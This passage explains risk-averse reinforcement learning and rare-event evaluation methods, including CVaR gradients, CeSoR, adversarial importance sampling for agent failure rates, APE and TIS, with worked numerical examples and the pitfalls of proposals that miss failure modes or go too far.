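In an ordinary policy gradient, we can subtract any constant from the return without changing the expected update. Here the constant must be the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 900 and an episode that ends in a fall has a return of 400. If we subtract the cut-off, the episode scores −500 and its actions become less likely. If we don't, it scores +400 and its actions become more likely, because the sum includes no successful episodes to outweigh them. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out the cut-off can be arbitrarily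 large and does not disappear with more data. GCVaR, which subtracts the cut-off, has a bias that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$.

GCVaR's main weakness is that it discards most of the data. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 400 episodes, only 20 affect the update. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most $\alpha$ times its former value. The tail distribution multiplies the probability of each bad episode by $1/\alpha$, so the correcting weight is $\alpha$ for all of them. If $H$ is one episode's contribution before weighting and $g$ is the true gradient, the variance per episode is

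$$\mathbb E_{p_\alpha}[\alpha^2H^2]-g^2=\alpha\,\mathbb E_p[H^2]-g^2\;\le\;\alpha\left(\mathbb E_p[H^2]-g^2\right).$$

All 400 episodes are then useful, and ordinary sampling would need at least 8,000 to do as well. The proof assumes that the error in the cut-off is negligible. That is a strong assumption, because finding the cut-off accurately also requires a lot of ordinary data.

### CeSoR

Designers can't sample from the tail directly, since nobody knows which episodes will go badly before running them. They can often choose the conditions, though. Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), learns which conditions tend to produce bad episodes. In its standard form, each update has five steps:

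1. Draw the conditions for 400 episodes, 80 from their ordinary distribution and 320 from an adjusted one.
2. Run the episodes. Those with ordinary conditions get a weight of 1. The others get the ordinary probability of their conditions divided by the adjusted probability, clipped to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Estimate the cut-off from the 80 ordinary episodes. For the next step only, raise it if necessary so that enough episodes count as bad.
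4. Refit the adjusted distribution to the conditions of the bad episodes, using the weights.
5. Update the policy with a CVaR gradient such as GCVaR.

Each weight is a single ratio, regardless of the episode's length. The cut-off is less reliable. It is the fourth-lowest of 80 returns for $\alpha=0.05$ and the lowest for $\alpha=0.01$, so the condition for the $\alpha$ bound hardly holds.

CeSoR also becomes risk-averse gradually. At update $m$ of $M$, the policy trains on the worst fraction

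$$\alpha'=\max\left\{\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right\}$$

of episodes. In a run of 250 updates with $\alpha=0.05$, this fraction starts near 1, is 0.525 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200.

The gradual start prevents a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their maze with a guard, an agent that wanders without reaching the goal or meeting the guard gets a return of −32. During GCVaR training, up to 90 per cent of episodes ended this way. The cut-off was then also −32, so $R_i-\hat q_\alpha$ was zero for every episode that counted and the policy did not change. In some batches, up to half the episodes took the safe long route, but none of these were in the bottom 5 per cent, so they did not affect the update. Larger batches don't help. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance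 that the policy changes within a million updates is below one in ten million.

In the maze, only the full algorithm learned the long route. The adjusted conditions alone still led to blindness, and with only the gradual start the agent learned to take the short cut past the guard. Greenberg and colleagues attribute the full algorithm's success to oversampling the guard, which they say keeps the agent cautious while $\alpha'$ is high. But exact weights would cancel the effect of oversampling on the expected update, and at $\alpha'=1$ the agent would maximise its average return, which favours the short cut. Clipping the weights may help explain why the agent stays cautious. Suppose the adjusted distribution has a guard in 80 per cent of episodes and an average payment of 64 points, instead of 20 per cent and 32 points. An episode with a guard and a payment of 128 points should then have a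 weight of 0.07, but clipping raises it to 0.2, so the worst encounters count about three times as much as they should.

The table describes what each agent learned on the three benchmarks.

| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | GCVaR | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a guard | Takes the short cut | Doesn't learn the safe route | Takes the long, safe route |
| Following an erratic driver | Has rare crashes | Stays much too far behind | Keeps a safe distance and avoids the crashes |
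| Allocating servers to user requests | Uses 4 by default and is slow at peaks | Uses 8 at all times | Uses 5 by default and adds more at peaks |

In the driving task, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and the car in front made 20 random choices per episode, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of hard braking. About 4 per cent of ordinary episodes therefore included an emergency stop. CeSoR made these stops and sharp turns more common in training, and its CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the other agents'. This figure doesn't separate the effect of better sampling from that of the gradual start. GCVaR learned so poorly that even the ordinary agent had a better CVaR. CeSoR needs control over at least some of the conditions, and a person must choose the family of distributions for them.

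Designers who can't control the conditions, as in financial markets, can extrapolate from moderately bad episodes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to all losses above a threshold $u$, and train a neural network on the CVaR that the distribution predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes exceed $u$, by 50 points on average. In the simplest case, where the excesses follow an exponential distribution, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent is $u+50(1+\log 10)$, or about $u+165$. A direct estimate would use only the ten worst episodes. In a test on hedging financial risk, the extrapolating agent lost less in extreme markets than one trained on direct estimates, and behaved much like it in normal markets. The method can't account for a new kind of failure that occurs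 only at losses larger than those recorded.

### Learning from weaker agents

Importance-weighted adversarial episodes can also measure how often a finished agent fails. Uesato and colleagues (2018) chose starting conditions with a learned predictor of failure. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for the predictor, so they trained it on episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent was weaker. The predictor takes the starting conditions and the stage of training as input, and learns which poses or tracks are difficult.

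This works if weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. The predictions don't have to reflect how much the agent has improved, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged.

The adversary controls only the start of the episode, and later randomness still helps to decide whether the agent fails. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The second moment of the weighted estimate is $\sum_x p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when

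$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The square root matters a great deal. Suppose 1 per cent of starting poses are awkward and lead to a fall one time in 100, while the others lead to a fall one time in a million. The best proposal starts about half the episodes in awkward poses and needs 25 times fewer episodes than ordinary sampling. Without the square root, a proposal proportional to $p(x)f(x)$ starts 99 per cent of episodes in awkward poses and has no advantage over ordinary sampling, because a fall from a normal pose has a weight of about 100.

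| Median number of episodes | Simulated car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give totals for one agent rather than medians, and their estimates had a 95 per cent chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. Uesato and colleagues report that the predictor found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer episodes, but estimated failure rates with only 14 and 34 times fewer. The reduction is smaller for rates because estimating a rate takes more than one failure.

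They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In ordinary testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the predictor's estimates, they chose an agent at least three times as reliable as the one they would have picked from ordinary testing alone.

### An adversary at every step

Some failures develop through a series of events that no starting condition determines. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, let the adversary choose a disturbance at every step. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), learns the failure probability $V$ and the zero-variance proposal together. After each step, it moves $V(s)$ towards

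$$\frac{p(b\mid s,a)}{q(b\mid s,a)}\,\big[r+V(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is 1 if the step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. It then makes the disturbance more likely if $r+V(s')$ is greater than $V(s)$. A minimum value for $q$ keeps the one-step weight bounded. APE needs to know the ordinary probabilities of the disturbances, but not how they affect the environment.

In a small grid world where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, APE's estimate settled after about 550 episodes, compared with about 19,000 for plain sampling. In a harder test, a car turning left across traffic had 1.7 collisions per million episodes. APE used about 1,000 episodes, and collisions eventually occurred in 75 per cent of them. Plain sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of recording a collision.

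APE's estimates in the harder test were still rough, averaging 2.8 per million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9. In a simulated moon landing with a failure rate of 1.3 per 1,000, APE's standard deviation was three times that of plain sampling. APE's estimate is the learned value of the starting state, so errors in $V$ can bias it, whereas errors in Uesato and colleagues' predictor affect only the variance. Xu and colleagues' proof that APE converges covers only problems small enough to store the values in a table.

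### Choosing which steps to simulate

If a simulator can start from any state, designers don't have to run whole episodes. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked which states and actions to simulate to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR most accurately. Their method, TIS, fits a model of what follows each state and action, then calculates the CVaR from the model. It needs no importance weights, because simulating lurches more often makes the model of them more accurate without raising their probability in the model.

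For each state-action pair, TIS calculates how much the result of one extra simulated step would change the CVaR estimate, adding up the effects everywhere the pair occurs in an episode. Let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of this change for pair $g$, and $n_g$ the number of times the simulator runs that pair. The mean squared error is then approximately $\sum_g\sigma_g^2/n_g$, which, for a fixed total number of steps, is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. If two pairs have $\sigma_g$ values of 1 and 3, splitting 1,000 simulated steps equally between them gives an error of 0.020, while splitting them 250 to 750 gives 0.016.

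On CliffWalking, a grid with a cliff and a slippery floor, TIS had a 41 per cent lower mean squared error than a method that simulated pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them. Its error was 76 per cent lower than that of complete rollouts with the same number of steps. This second difference reflects both being able to start simulations anywhere and choosing where to start them.

The values of $\sigma_g$ come from a small pilot sample. If the sample misses a rare disaster, TIS can give too small a share to the pair where it occurs. Bourigault and colleagues saw this when they evaluated six language models that answer a question and then repeatedly review the answer. For two of the models, TIS had a larger error than an equal split. Averaging the TIS shares with shares based on visits fixed the problem and brought the error below 10 per cent of an equal split's for all six.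 With enough data, the averaged version has at most twice the error of the best possible allocation.

Sometimes estimating the CVaR requires no special treatment of the tail. Suppose an episode earns 400 points if the walker falls, which happens one time in 10,000, and exactly 2,000 otherwise. The worst 5 per cent of episodes then include every fall, so the CVaR is $(\mathbb E[R]-0.95\times2{,}000)/0.05$, or 1,996.8. It depends only on the average return, so the best allocation for estimating the average is also the best for estimating the CVaR.

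### Missed ways of failing

A proposal that covers only some kinds of failure gives a low estimate with a small apparent error. Suppose the walker falls forwards in one ordinary episode out of 10,000 and sideways equally often. With a trained adversary, it falls forwards in half the episodes but sideways in only one in ten million. A thousand weighted episodes will almost certainly give a fall rate of about 0.000100, with a standard error of 0.000003, although the true rate is 0.0002. The weights will average close to 1, so checking their average doesn't reveal the problem either. If one of the thousand episodes ended in a sideways fall, its weight would be 1,000 and the estimated probability of a fall would jump to slightly more than 1.

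Corso and colleagues observed the same error in a pendulum that random torques could tip to the left or right. The true failure rate was about 2 in 100,000. With a single Gaussian proposal, the estimates from 50,000 episodes were 51 per cent too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across ten repetitions. The proposal had usually specialised in tipping the pendulum one way. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore poor evidence of accuracy if every run trains its adversary in the same way. In one of Xu and colleagues' driving tests, the cross-entropy method caused more collisions than APE, yet all five of its estimates were close to zero when the true rate was 6 per cent. Xu and colleagues suspect that it too had covered only some of the ways to crash.

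Several proposals can cover several kinds of failure. Corso and colleagues train $K$ of them, assign each sampled trajectory to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and update each proposal only on its own trajectories. The weights use the average of all the proposals:

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k(x)}.$$

With two proposals, one learned to tip the pendulum left and the other right, and the average error fell from −51 to −4 per cent. But designers have to guess how many proposals are enough, and early tests failed when the adversary had to control many disturbances at once.

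Another common remedy is to mix in ordinary samples. If a fifth of the episodes are ordinary and the weights use the mixed distribution, the denominator is at least $0.2\,p(x)$, so no weight can exceed 5. A fifth of CeSoR's episodes are ordinary, but it divides by the adjusted distribution alone, which is why its weights need an upper limit. With weights based on the mixed distribution, a sideways fall in the walking example would raise the estimate by 0.005 instead of 1, but the chance of seeing no sideways falls in 1,000 episodes would still be 98 per cent. Ordinary samples limit the error caused by a failure that the adjusted distribution misses, but they rarely include that failure. They didn't improve the pendulum estimates, because the ordinary distribution never produced a failure.

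Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the adversary and using the plain-sampling estimate if plain sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of sampling. They also built the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, so the adversary keeps testing unfamiliar ones. They could check their final estimates against 20 million ordinary episodes, which would be infeasible with a physical robot.

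### Proposals that go too far

A proposal can also be too aggressive. In the three-state example, tilting with $\eta=1$ turns 94 per cent of landings into lurches. This works very well for estimating the ordinary probability of a lurch, but very badly for estimating the average value of a landing, because clean landings become so rare that each has a weight of 235. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 landings with the ordinary estimator.

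| Proposal | Probability of a lurch | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landings | 0.0031 | 0.05 |
| Tilted, $\eta=1$ | 0.00008 | 4.6 |
| One-fifth ordinary, four-fifths tilted | 0.00018 | 0.60 |

Mixing in ordinary landings makes the estimate for lurches somewhat less accurate but makes the other estimate much better. A training run needs a mixture more than a test that measures only one failure rate, because it uses the same data for several purposes, such as finding the cut-off, fitting a critic and updating the policy.

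The shape of the proposal also affects the error. In October 2026, Li and colleagues studied failures caused by weak Gaussian noise. Exponential tilting shifts the centre of the noise to the most likely point of failure, which lies on the boundary between success and failure. Many samples then land on the safe side, and others land much deeper in the failure region than real failures do. If $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the noise, the relative error for a fixed number of samples grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Keeping the same relative error when $\varepsilon$ falls a hundredfold therefore requires ten times as many samples.

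Their improved proposal follows the shape of real failures by using an exponential distribution for the distance past the boundary and adjusting the spread along the boundary to its curvature. It also puts a few samples on the near side in case the estimated boundary is slightly wrong. Its relative error shrinks as failures become rarer, at least near the most likely point of failure. In a simulation of water waves with very weak noise, the error from 10,000 samples was 0.8 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for tilting, which would need about 300 times as many samples to reach the same error. Tilting did better with the strongest noise, so Li and colleagues also built a version that moves towards tilting as the noise increases.

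They also find that a Gaussian proposal fitted by the cross-entropy method can produce an estimate with infinite variance. Just past the boundary, the probability of real failures falls off roughly exponentially, while a fitted Gaussian falls off much faster, so the weights grow without limit as failures become more extreme. Most runs of the cross-entropy method look accurate, but an occasional one has a huge error.

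The improved proposal needs gradients of the simulator, a smooth boundary and a single most likely point of failure. A walking robot is a difficult case because its feet hit the floor abruptly and it can fall to either side.
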